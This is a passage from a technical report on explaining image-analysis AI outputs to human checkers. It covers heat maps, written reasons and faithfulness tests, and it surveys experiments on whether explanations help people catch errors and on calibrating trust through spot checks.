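| Test of the feature | Replacing the hull with water lowers the score to 0.06. Replacing the pier with water lowers it to 0.95. |

The last row suggests that the software relied on the hull and hardly at all on the pier. Of the 300 random checks of "ship" outputs, 40 were of pier tiles, and those 40 included four of the six false alarms. An analyst who knew only the overall accuracy of 98% would trust this output too much.

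In the second specimen, cloud covers part of an empty tile.

| Item | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Output | No ship in the clear 62% of the tile. |
| Context | Open sea 12 km west of the harbour, 14 May, 10:20. Optical satellite, 1-metre pixels, breaking waves. A ferry route crosses the southern edge. |
| Searched for | Hulls at least 10 metres long. |
| Usable area | 62% clear, 8% under thin cloud and 30% under thick cloud, all outlined on the image. |
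| Rejected near-matches | White streak in the south-west, 0.04: no hull at either end, probably a wave. Bright spot beside the cloud, 0.01: only 4 metres long. |
| Score and observed accuracy | 0.96 for "no ship". Analysts have checked 45 tiles with similar cloud and found no missed ships in the clear parts. The miss rate there could still be as high as 8%. |
| Known condition of failure | The software misses small white boats among breaking waves. |
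| Test of the search | Engineers pasted a 15-metre boat into 20 places in clear water and 20 under thin cloud. The software found 19 in clear water and 9 under thin cloud. |

The 8% limit assumes that analysts notice 80% of missed ships. The output covers only the clear area because the software could not search reliably under thin cloud in the test, and neither software nor analyst can see through thick cloud. Reporting "no ship" for the whole tile would have hidden these limits on the search. The test is only a rough guide because the boats were pasted in.

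The coastguard can fill in most rows from charts, cloud outlines, scores and past checks. The row about which feature the software looked for is harder, because it is a claim about what happened inside the software. The reliability of that claim depends on how the explanation was produced.

### Boxes and heat maps

A typical detector passes the image through layers of small filters, which turn it into a grid of numbers that describe the patterns in each area. For each cell, it calculates a "ship" score and the edges of a possible box. It learns to do this from boxes people have drawn. Neighbouring cells often produce boxes around the same ship, so a final step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that largely overlap it.

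A box shows where the feature is but not which pixels produced the score, because the filters also take in pixels outside the box. For example, a nearby pier may have raised the score of a box drawn around a ship's hull. To test this, an engineer can fill the box with water copied from elsewhere in the tile and run the software again, then separately do the same to an area outside the box. The score should drop sharply only when the box is filled.

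Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test by blacking out the part of each X-ray where the disease was visible. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the disease in 47.4% of cases, while a model the team trained on radiologists' reasoning and where they looked did so in only 4%. MedGemma's rate ranged from 0% for fluid around the lung to 75% for air around it, so a good average would not show that a model is faithful for every kind of target. A black rectangle is also unlike anything in a normal X-ray and may itself affect the output, so in a tile showing a ship, it is better to replace the ship with water than with black.

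A heat map colours the image according to how much each area contributed to the output. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses the grids of numbers from a late layer of the network. Each grid A_k responds to a different pattern. The method calculates how much the "ship" score would change if the numbers in each grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight w_k. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

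heat map = max(0, Σ w_k × A_k)

Finally, it stretches the resulting grid over the image. The grid may have only a few cells on each side, so the smooth coloured patches look more precise than they are.

Another method covers or changes one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, notes that this takes a lot of computing. A map with 400 patches needs 400 extra runs per image.

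A heat map can show both context and feature, and bright colours on the pier would be a useful warning. Space Daily's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* recommends heat maps for finding misleading cues. But a heat map doesn't show what the software found useful in the area it highlights. For the classifier that separates dogs from cats by colour, the map would probably highlight the animal's coat, which most people would find reassuring even though the classifier is relying on the coat's colour.

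An engineer can test a heat map by replacing the hottest areas with water and comparing the fall in the score with the fall after replacing random areas of the same size. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test, which replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working back. The randomized model can no longer recognize ships, so its map should look different. Adebayo's team found that some popular methods still produced much the same map, so these methods were mostly tracing edges in the image. Passing this test shows that a map depends on what the model has learned, but not that the map is accurate.

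A heat map's resemblance to where experts look is not a good test either. Sharma and colleagues compared two models, one of which was also trained on records of where radiologists looked. That model classified diseases more accurately, but its heat maps matched the radiologists' attention slightly less well, with the average correlation falling from 0.08 to about zero.

### Similar training examples and named features

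Some systems explain an output by showing the training images that the model treats as most similar to the new tile. The model reduces each image to a list of numbers just before its final decision. The system stores this list for every training image, finds the stored lists closest to the new tile's, and shows the matching images with their labels.

The matching training images show both an object and its surroundings, and the analyst has to work out which made them similar. If all three show ships at the same pier, the software may have matched the pier. A quick test is to replace the hull with water and search again. The matches should change if they depend on the hull. Another test, which takes more computation, is to remove the matching images from the training set, retrain the model and measure how far the score falls. Removing the same number of random images should make less difference.

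Other models compute their output from named visual features. People label the training images for features such as "pointed bow", "wake" and "gap between hull and pier". One part of the model learns to score each feature, and the final part multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The analyst can see how much each feature contributed to the output.

This form shows whatever features and context people put on the list, and these take a lot of labelling. A score may also respond to something other than what its name suggests. If the "wake" score rises in rough water, for example, the explanation will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. An engineer can test this by removing a wake from the image to see whether the "wake" score falls, then adding rough water to see whether it rises.

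### Written reasons

A vision-language model can write its explanation in ordinary sentences. It converts patches of the image and the words of the question into lists of numbers. It then produces text one word or part of a word at a time, each chosen to fit the image, the question and the text so far. Some models write their reasoning before the answer, and others explain the answer afterwards. Training mostly rewards plausible text and correct answers, and a model can produce both without describing how it reached its answer.

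A written reason can cover context, feature and alternatives in one readable paragraph. It can also describe the image incorrectly, or describe it correctly but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. These two faults need different tests, and researchers use the word "faithful" for explanations that pass either one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, give examples of the first fault in satellite images. Models described a swing-like structure that was not there, overlooked vehicles entering a car park, gave the wrong colour for a basketball court, and misjudged where a vehicle was. Sometimes a false reason came with a correct answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) checks for such errors by turning a written reason into questions and having a model answer each one from the image. An analyst can do the same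 by checking whether the image shows a pointed end, and whether it shows water between the hull and the pier.

Training can make written reasons more accurate. *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2025) trains a model to tie each step to visible evidence. Liu's team trained a separate program to find false statements, then used its reports to teach models to correct their reasoning. Average scores on four sets of satellite-image questions rose by 3 to 12 points. But when an answer was already right, the method kept it and changed only the reasoning. The new reason may be true where the old one was false, but that does not show that the model used it to reach the answer. The error-finding program also needs the correct answer, which nobody has for a live tile.

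Researchers test whether a model used its stated reason by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. The simplest change is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, each model confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. On six standard tests, four models kept about 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without images, because the wording of the questions gave away so much. Their written reasoning looked the same as reasoning about a real image, so reading it more carefully would not have exposed the problem. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to flag individual cases. The coastguard could submit its usual question with a blank tile. If the model still describes a ship at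 the pier, its answer is coming from the question or its own expectations.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, changed the feature that a model had cited. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image and explains its answer.
2. A language model picks out the visual feature on which the explanation depends.
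3. An image editor changes that feature and tries to leave everything else alone, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green.
4. The first model answers again, and a language model judges whether the new answer fits the change and whether the new explanation mentions it.

The explanation scores 1 if it passes both parts of the last step and 0 otherwise. Over 120 images, five models averaged between 0.44 and 0.67. The highest average, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell to 0.56 when a different language model chose the features and judged the results, so the scores depend partly on the judge. A faithful explanation can also fail. If a ship has both a clear hull and a wake, the answer may stay the same after an editor removes the wake, even though the model used both.

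*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) changes one important detail in a medical model's written reasoning about an image, such as left to right, so that a reader relying on the text alone would give a different answer. If the model's answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably had little influence on it. If the answer changes, the model may be using its reasoning or simply deferring to the text it was given, and the paper tries to distinguish the two.

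Some models crop and enlarge parts of an image before they answer, which looks like a record of where they found the evidence. *CodeV* (2025) checks whether any of the crops contains the object in question. This check is a useful start, but a model might produce the right crops and still answer without using them. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing the requested crops with random ones from the same image. Two of six models were almost unaffected. One of them, DeepEyes, scored 83.3% with the real crops and 83.8% with random ones on a test of small details. Another model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, partly because it kept requesting new crops until it reached its limit.

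Wang's team also sorted individual runs of four models. In 35 to 73% of the runs, either the crops made almost no difference or the model already strongly favoured the right answer before cropping the image. In the second case, the crop may be harmless, but it isn't the reason for the answer.

### Comparing the answer with the marked location

An output can also pair a correct answer with a mark in the wrong place. Mohinta and Cardona (2026), in *Spatial Action Review*, built a dashboard to find such cases in electron-microscope images of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A vision-language model answers a multiple-choice question about a small image region and, in a separate request, places a point on every mitochondrion it can find. The points pass if they land on at least half of the mitochondria that people have outlined. The dashboard sorts the regions into four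 groups, shown here for 541 regions.

| | Points pass | Points fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 124 | 148 |
| Answer wrong | 107 | 162 |

Mohinta and Cardona call the 148 regions with right answers and failing points "silent failures". A scientist who reads only the answer would approve these regions, and another program might then use the points to trace the mitochondria. Silent failures make up 27.4% of all regions and 54.4% of those with right answers. The points passed in 46% of regions with right answers and 40% of those with wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance, so a right answer was almost no evidence that the points were right.

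From this table, a user can open the regions in any group and see the answer, the points and the outlined mitochondria together. Another view breaks down silent failures by dataset and type of question. The user can change the pass mark, and then accept the points, send the region to an expert, hold it for a stricter check or flag the model for revision. The dashboard records each decision and the pass mark at the time.

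Mohinta and Cardona also compared five versions of the model on 753 regions. Training it on answers alone raised its accuracy from 43.7% to 50.6%, but silent failures also rose, from 33.6% to 38.1%, which anyone choosing a version by its answers would have missed.

A silent failure does not always mean that the model had a bad reason for its answer. A model needs to see only one mitochondrion to answer correctly that some are present, but its points fail unless they cover at least half of the mitochondria. Questions about presence had the highest rates of silent failure, although there were only 42 such questions. A region can also pass with stray points, and 172 of the 231 passing regions had at least one. An empty region fails if the model puts any points in it, and the model did so in all six.

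The dashboard needs images in which people have already outlined the objects. The coastguard can make a similar comparison in its spot check, using the positions its analysts mark.

### Several levels of detail

An explanation is of limited use if the analyst can only accept the whole result or redo it by hand. Lindvall and Molin (2020), in *Verification Staircase*, call this choice a "verification cliff". They propose a staircase instead, which lets a user who doubts a result step down to more detailed levels and correct it there.

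One example is a tool for pathologists, who estimate what share of a patient's cancer cells have a brown-stained edge. Treatment is likely to work if the share is above 50% and unlikely to work if it is below 1%. At the top level, the tool shows the overall percentage with a margin of error. Below that, it shows groups of similar-looking cells, and the pathologist can correct a whole group at once. At the next level, she can enlarge and correct single cells, and at the bottom level she counts cells by hand. Every correction immediately updates the percentage.

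Lindvall and Molin considered a heat map but rejected it, because nobody could check and correct a decision for every pixel. Instead, their tool takes small image patches at regular intervals across the tissue. The first version didn't group the patches, and when a result was close to a treatment limit, pathologists had to check so many that they went back to counting by hand. The designers then noticed that the software often made the same mistake on similar patches, so they grouped them. The coastguard could use the same design for a busy harbour, showing the number of ships first, then groups of similar boxes, and then each box in its surroundings. An analyst who recognised a group of pontoons wrongly marked as ships could remove them all in one step.

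Three pathologists who had not helped design the tool tried it. They wanted to start with individual cells and said they would need time alone with the tool to learn what kinds of mistakes it made. They were cautiously optimistic about learning when to use each level, but Lindvall and Molin describe the results as mostly anecdotal.

Used as a spot check, this design may never show the user the mistakes made with high confidence, because it presents the least certain groups first and encourages her to stop once she finds few errors. The margin of error does not reflect these mistakes, because it accounts for the limited number of patches but not for uncorrected wrong labels. Adding a few randomly chosen patches from the most confident groups would give her a chance of finding them.

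## Whether explanations help checkers find errors

An analyst who sees a marked hull and a list of reasons may check the output more closely, or may feel that someone has already checked it. Researchers have found both reactions. To learn which one an explanation produces, the coastguard has to count separately the correct outputs analysts accept and the wrong ones they reject. An explanation helps if both numbers rise.

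### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose two similar groups of analysts judge the same 1,000 "ship" outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One group sees each output with only a plain box, and the other also sees an explanation.

| | Box only | Box and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 810 of 900 (90%) | 873 of 900 (97%) |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
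| All outputs accepted | 850 (85%) | 933 (93%) |
| All correct decisions | 870 (87%) | 913 (91%) |

The explanation makes analysts agree with the software more often. They also make more correct decisions overall, because nine in ten outputs are right, but they catch a third fewer errors. A duty officer who has to act on every output might accept that. But in a spot check, the explanation makes the analysts worse at their job, which is to find errors. If they notice 40% of errors instead of 60%, finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to 2.5% instead of 1.7%.

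Much of the research does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so tallies of its results are less useful than the details of individual experiments. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) found that explanations raised trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, which could be good or bad depending on whether the AI was right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counted 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

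### Heat maps for circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. It reports two randomised experiments with people who inspect images for a living. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the software. Some also saw a heat map of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. They too saw either a score alone or a score with a heat map.

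| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Circuit boards, score and heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Chest X-rays, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Chest X-rays, score and heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% |

In the factory, workers with heat maps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for those without, and took no longer, at about five seconds per board. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the software alone.

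The radiologists' overall results also improved, but they rejected fewer of the software's errors. Both groups found 90% of the lesions. The gain came from X-rays without lesions, where the rate of false reports fell from about 32% to 23%. The signal detection formulas from the discussion of rare targets, with "accept" in place of "target", show roughly what changed. The radiologists' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones rose a little, from about 0.8 to 0.9, while their criterion for accepting an output dropped from −0.2 to −0.45. The heat maps seem mainly to have made them readier to accept whatever the software reported, which improved their average because the software was right more often than it was wrong.

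The figures for wrong outputs are less reliable than they might seem from the number of participants. The software's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays, with two missed targets and three false alarms in each set. A different five errors might have given a different result, however many people judged them. Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test for the radiologists' drop from 57.7% to 50.8%, which could be due to chance. They also didn't test the heat map against a plain box. A box would also have directed workers to the suspicious part of the board, so the benefit may have come from knowing where to look and not from learning anything about the software.

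Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, studied a decision closer to a spot check. A medical student and seven trainee radiologists looked at X-rays that software had checked for pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung, and decided for each one whether to certify the software for similar images. Every X-ray came with a heat map, and half also came with four training images, two that the software had judged correctly and two that it had got wrong. The researchers chose the X-rays so that half of the software's answers were wrong.

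The participants certified the software for 46 of 64 correct outputs and 25 of 64 wrong ones. That is clearly better than guessing, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped, because participants had a heat map for every decision. Adding the training images made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants said they certified the software because they agreed with it. They had misread the X-ray in the same way as the software, despite seeing the explanation.

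In five more encouraging cases, participants agreed with the software but still declined to certify it, usually because they thought it had relied on the wrong part of the image or worked poorly for a certain kind of patient, such as someone with previous lung surgery. Analysts doing spot checks also need to distinguish a right answer from a dependable method. Five decisions by a handful of trainees are too few to show how well people do this.

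### Tumour locations and confidence scores

Adding information can also make people less accurate. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to classify ultrasound images of the breast as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without help and then ten with each of four displays:

1. the software's answer alone;
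2. the answer with a probability for each of the three classes;
3. the answer, the probabilities and the estimated location of any tumour;
4. all of these, with separate areas of high and low confidence around the tumour.

Average accuracy was about 74% with either of the two simpler displays, and about seven percentage points lower with either of the two that included the tumour's location. All four displays were better than no help.

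The displays always came in the same order, so the clinicians may have been getting tired by the time they reached the third. The results also do not show whether they accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones. They agreed with the software less often under the fullest display, which suggests they rejected more right ones. An outline in the wrong place could lead a clinician to reject a correct label. Since the software was right 81% of the time, a clinician who accepted every answer would have been more accurate than the group's average under every display.

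*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) examines how clinicians responded to the probabilities, apparently in the same experiment. When the highest probability was below 90%, clinicians agreed less and took longer, which is sensible. The paper also warns that probabilities of 90% or more led to over-reliance, but the evidence for this is poor. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high probabilities than with none, and 8.7 points lower with low ones, yet only the smaller difference is reported as statistically significant. The two significance values may have been swapped in the table.

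A larger study, *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021), found no benefit from displaying confidence. Its 74 participants, mostly students, saw 160 everyday pictures with labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Half of the labels were wrong, and half of the pictures were cropped and blurred. Participants accepted 87% of the right labels and 7% of the wrong ones when the picture was clear, compared with 60% and 31% when it was blurred.

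Each participant used four versions of the screen. One had no confidence information, and the others showed it as a colour, a percentage or a bar chart of the five most likely labels. None of the three displays helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, even on blurred pictures, where they most needed help. Half of the participants still preferred the bar chart, which added almost three seconds per picture, and only 7% preferred the screen without confidence information. Asking analysts which display they find most helpful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

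### Explanations that make wrong outputs convincing

In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), 950 online participants judged image classifiers from their explanations. In one task, each person saw a picture of a bird and an explanation of the classifier's answer, and said whether the answer was right. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds. People who saw heat maps believed 72% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With another method, which matches parts of the bird to patches of training images, the figures were 73% and 54%.

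In a second task, participants saw heat maps for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right 71% of the time on pictures the software had classified correctly. They were right only 26% of the time on pictures it had misclassified, which is about what they would have scored by guessing, so the heat maps were of almost no use for finding errors.

Kim and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that people tend to believe an answer that comes with an explanation. But no group judged answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the belief the explanations caused. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes HIVE for using fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for leaving out the similarity scores that the patch-matching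 models use. This criticism weakens the results for matched patches more than those for heat maps.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) reports that explanations can sway physicians too. In the study, 220 radiologists and other physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. Some of the advice came with a "local" explanation, which marked part of the image, and some with a "global" one, which showed similar images from earlier cases. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians followed the advice more often and considered it for less time when the explanation was local. Their "simple trust", a measure based on how quickly they agreed or disagreed with the advice, was also higher with local explanations,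 whether the advice was right or wrong.

The result for simple trust only just reached statistical significance. If it holds, it is a reason to be wary of boxes, the most common explanation in image analysis. Prinster and colleagues add that the type of explanation influenced physicians without their being aware of it. Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?* explains that the boxes in the study were also tighter when the assistant's stated confidence was high, so a tight box may look like good evidence when it only shows the confidence score in another form.

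### Written explanations

In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the chip company NVIDIA to write out its reasoning about an X-ray as a radiologist would. Two radiologists tried it on ten cases. For each case, they first wrote a report without help, then saw the model's list of findings, and finally saw its full reasoning with a draft report. For abnormal X-rays, the time per report fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5. The radiologists said the reasoning made them more confident and did not bias them towards wrong conclusions.

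Myronenko and colleagues say the reasoning helped the two radiologists audit errors, but they did not measure how many errors the radiologists caught. One radiologist noticed that the model had reported a tube that wasn't there. People are also poor judges of their own bias, as the physicians in Prinster's study showed. The time saving is hard to interpret because the radiologists already knew each case when they reached the last stage, and a draft report saves typing whether or not anyone reads the reasoning.

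A larger experiment from Australia's national science agency did measure error detection, although with text instead of images. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people answers that software had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third read an explanation written by a language model. The averages in the paper imply roughly these results:

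| What people saw | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| Written explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% |

This closely resembles the invented example at the start of this section. People who read the explanation agreed with the software far more than the other groups did and missed most of its errors, but they were no less confident in their judgements. Oddly, they did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the system that produced the answers more. The harm was mostly in longer answers, such as lists and summaries, which are hard to check. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts such as place names.

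The design put written explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer. A model free to disagree might have exposed more errors, but many systems produce explanations the same way, by asking a model to justify an answer it has already reached. The model was also fairly small, and the participants had no professional stake in the result.

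### Whether explanations work by making outputs cheaper to verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a reason for such mixed results. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. In their example, software reports that a maze has a way through, and a person can either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the software also draws the path, she can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, suppose software classifies a film review as positive and highlights the cheerful phrases. The highlights may show exactly what influenced the software, but the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the critic liked the film.

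Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people with the software did better than either could alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when the software gave no explanation. The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Only three of the comparisons involved classifying images, and they judge that the explanation did not allow verification in any of them.

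Their argument fits several of the experiments above. A factory worker with a heat map and a picture of a faultless board can compare the same spot on both, which is about as easy as verification gets. Relevant paragraphs let a reader check an answer against its source, while a written justification gives her an argument to accept or reject and a confidence score gives her nothing to check. Ingram's participants got much worse at spotting wrong labels when the researchers blurred the pictures, which made the labels harder to verify. HIVE's heat maps showed non-experts which part of a bird had mattered, but not what that part should look like in the right species.

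The chest X-rays fit Fok and Weld's account less well. A heat map shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion, which is the hard part. This would explain why the heat maps helped less than they did in the factory, but not why they might make errors harder to catch. The breast images raise the same problem. Knowing where a tumour is does little to show whether it is malignant, so on this account the location should have been useless, yet accuracy fell.

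Prinster's result is the hardest for the theory to explain. A box on an X-ray seems easier to check than a set of similar images, and physicians did spend less time on it, but they also showed more simple trust when the advice was wrong. Making a check easier is evidently not enough if people take the box as a reason to skip the check. Fok and Weld do acknowledge that explanations can increase trust whether or not the software is right, and that this improves results when the software is better than the person. Explanations therefore probably have two effects: they make people readier to accept an output, and some also make errors easier to see. The second effect was stronger in the factory, and the first was stronger in the Australian experiment with written explanations.

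The theory may also be hard to disprove, because whenever an explanation fails to help, someone can say afterwards that it did not really allow verification. A fairer test would measure how long one group of people takes to verify outputs with each kind of explanation, then use those times to predict which kind will help a second group. None of the experiments described here did this. Verifiability is a good guide to design for now, but it does not guarantee that people will catch more errors.

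### What this means for the feature and its context

For a "ship" output, verifiability is another reason to put the marked feature first, with a close-up beside it. Adding a picture of the same berth with no ship in it, next to the marked image, would copy the arrangement that worked in the factory. Fok and Weld suggest, but have not tested, that software choosing among several options should show the evidence for each. This supports including the nearest alternative, as long as the analyst can see a pontoon and a hull side by side instead of just reading that the software chose the hull.

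Context can help a checker test an output or merely make the output seem likely. If the software reports a fishing boat at a berth, the checker can compare the image with one from three days earlier, when the berth was empty. A note that fishing boats often use the harbour is also true and relevant, but it gives her a reason to accept the report without looking and cannot expose an error. It makes sense to put comparison images on the checking screen and keep background information one click away, for tiles she cannot judge from the image alone.

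Written reasons are safest when they are short and refer to things in the image, such as "pointed at the east end". An analyst who reads a paragraph defending the output is more likely to agree with it than to find a mistake. The software can also describe what it found and leave the analyst to judge whether the output is correct.

"No ship" outputs are harder to support with explanations. Fok and Weld point out that an explanation in the maze task can verify only that a way through exists, because a path that crosses a wall does not prove that there is no other way through. Similarly, marking a hull can establish that a tile contains a ship, but no mark can establish that a tile contains none. Outlines of cloud and a few rejected near-matches reduce the work of searching the tile, but the checker still has to search it. None of the experiments above tested whether these aids help people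 find missed targets. Until someone does, the coastguard should not assume that explanations have made its "no ship" checks more sensitive.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about software that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual tumours on the scan, and their confidence fell when it exposed a mistake. The explanation did not help them check how the software had combined the tumours into an overall stage.

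Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful. If the outline follows a hull, there is a ship in the tile, even if the software reached its answer by looking at the pier. They exclude auditing from this claim, because it aims to find out whether software will work on other images. A spot check involves both single decisions and auditing. The analyst can use an unfaithful explanation to count errors if it is easy to verify, but she still needs the results of an engineer's test of the feature to judge whether the software will find the next ship, away from any pier.

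### Testing an explanation before using it

The percentages in these experiments will not apply directly to a new system. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the classifiers in HIVE and the pneumothorax study are also several generations old. Newer models make fewer glaring mistakes, so the errors that remain may be more plausible and harder to catch. Their written explanations are also more fluent. Most of the experiments showed people the software's answer along with the image, whereas the coastguard's analysts judge each tile before seeing the software's answer. That should protect them somewhat, but there is little direct evidence about explanations shown after a person has committed to an answer.

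The coastguard can run its own test by mixing right outputs with ones that earlier spot checks confirmed were wrong. It shows half of its analysts the explanation and the other half only a plain box, then compares both rates from the table of invented numbers. The number of wrong outputs matters most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of errors caught, the coastguard needs about 100 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. A fall from 60% to 50% takes about 390. Five analysts in each group could provide the 100 judgements by judging 20 wrong tiles each, but judgements by the same person or of the same tile are related, so the true requirement is somewhat higher.

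Wrong outputs will be more common in such a test than in real work, which may make analysts more alert than usual. The detection rates may therefore be too high, but the comparison between the two groups is still fair because both see the same tiles. If the explanation leads analysts to accept more outputs and catch fewer errors, the coastguard can leave it off the checking screen and keep it for the engineers.

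## Whether spot checks give people the right level of trust

The coastguard's analysts form their impressions of the software partly from the tiles they check. Its duty officers, who decide whether to send a boat, form theirs from reports, colleagues' stories and the last false alarm. Recording an error rate in a spreadsheet does not change what anyone believes about the software. For their trust to be calibrated, both groups need to expect roughly the accuracy the software has on each kind of image they deal with.

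### Measuring trust against accuracy

The simplest measure subtracts the software's actual accuracy from the accuracy a person expects:

trust gap = perceived accuracy − actual accuracy

The coastguard can measure the gap by asking each officer how many of the next 100 "ship" outputs will be right, then subtracting the percentage that were right in the spot check. A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is distrust. The spot check only estimates the accuracy, however. Six false alarms in 300 "ship" tiles are consistent with an accuracy from about 95.7% to 99.3%, so an officer who answers "96" is not clearly wrong.

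A single gap can also hide errors that cancel out. Of those 300 tiles, the 40 beside piers included four false alarms, and the other 260 included two. Suppose two officers give separate answers for piers and for everywhere else.

| | Accuracy beside piers | Accuracy elsewhere | Overall trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-check result | 90% | 99% | – |
| Officer A expects | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
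| Officer B expects | 84% | 93% | −6 points |

Officer A's expectations of the system's accuracy are right on average, but Officer A will accept its outputs for piers too readily. Officer B is too pessimistic everywhere but knows where to be careful, because the difference he expects between piers and other places matches the real one. The coastguard should therefore measure the overall gap between expected and actual accuracy, and also check whether officers expect the right difference in accuracy between kinds of image.

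How people act on outputs matters more than what they believe about them. As in the test of explanations, the coastguard can count how many right and how many wrong outputs each person accepts. Because its analysts judge each tile before they see the output, it can get a sharper measure from whether they then change their answers. An analyst whose first answer differs from the software's should usually change it if the software is right and keep it if the software is wrong.

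People can become more confident in a model's predictions without following them more often. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed 1,224 people predictions from models with either low or high confidence scores. In one comparison, high scores raised people's belief that a prediction was right by about seven percentage points but had no reliable effect on how often they followed the predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have used the score as a reference point when reporting their belief, because both were on a scale from 0 to 1.

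Questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that no accuracy figure corresponds to a given score. If an officer rates the statement "The system performs reliably" five out of seven, nobody can tell whether that is too high. The coastguard also can't infer distrust from how often someone double-checks. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users and found no detectable link between how much they trusted the answers and how often they said they verified them. The survey used one question for each and relied on people's accounts of their own habits.

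### What one person can learn from a few checks

An analyst who checks 20 outputs and finds no errors may be more confident in the software than those checks justify. A system that is 99% accurate will produce 20 clean checks 82% of the time, and one that is 95% accurate, which makes five times as many errors, will do so 36% of the time. If she initially thought the two were equally likely, the clean run should make her only 70% sure that she has the more accurate one.

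She can tell the two systems apart much better with 100 checks, provided she allows for a few errors. Even the better system has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 checks without an error.

| Checks | Errors allowed | Chance that a 99% accurate system passes | Chance that a 95% accurate system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 2 | 92% | 12% |

Each analyst sees only part of the coastguard's sample. Suppose five analysts share the 300 "ship" tiles at random, 60 each, and between them recognise all six false alarms. The chance that at least one analyst sees no false alarms is nearly nine in ten. Any one analyst has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing three or more, which would suggest an error rate of at least 5%. The analysts could therefore disagree about the software without any of them making a mistake. To prevent this, the coastguard should show all of them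 the combined result.

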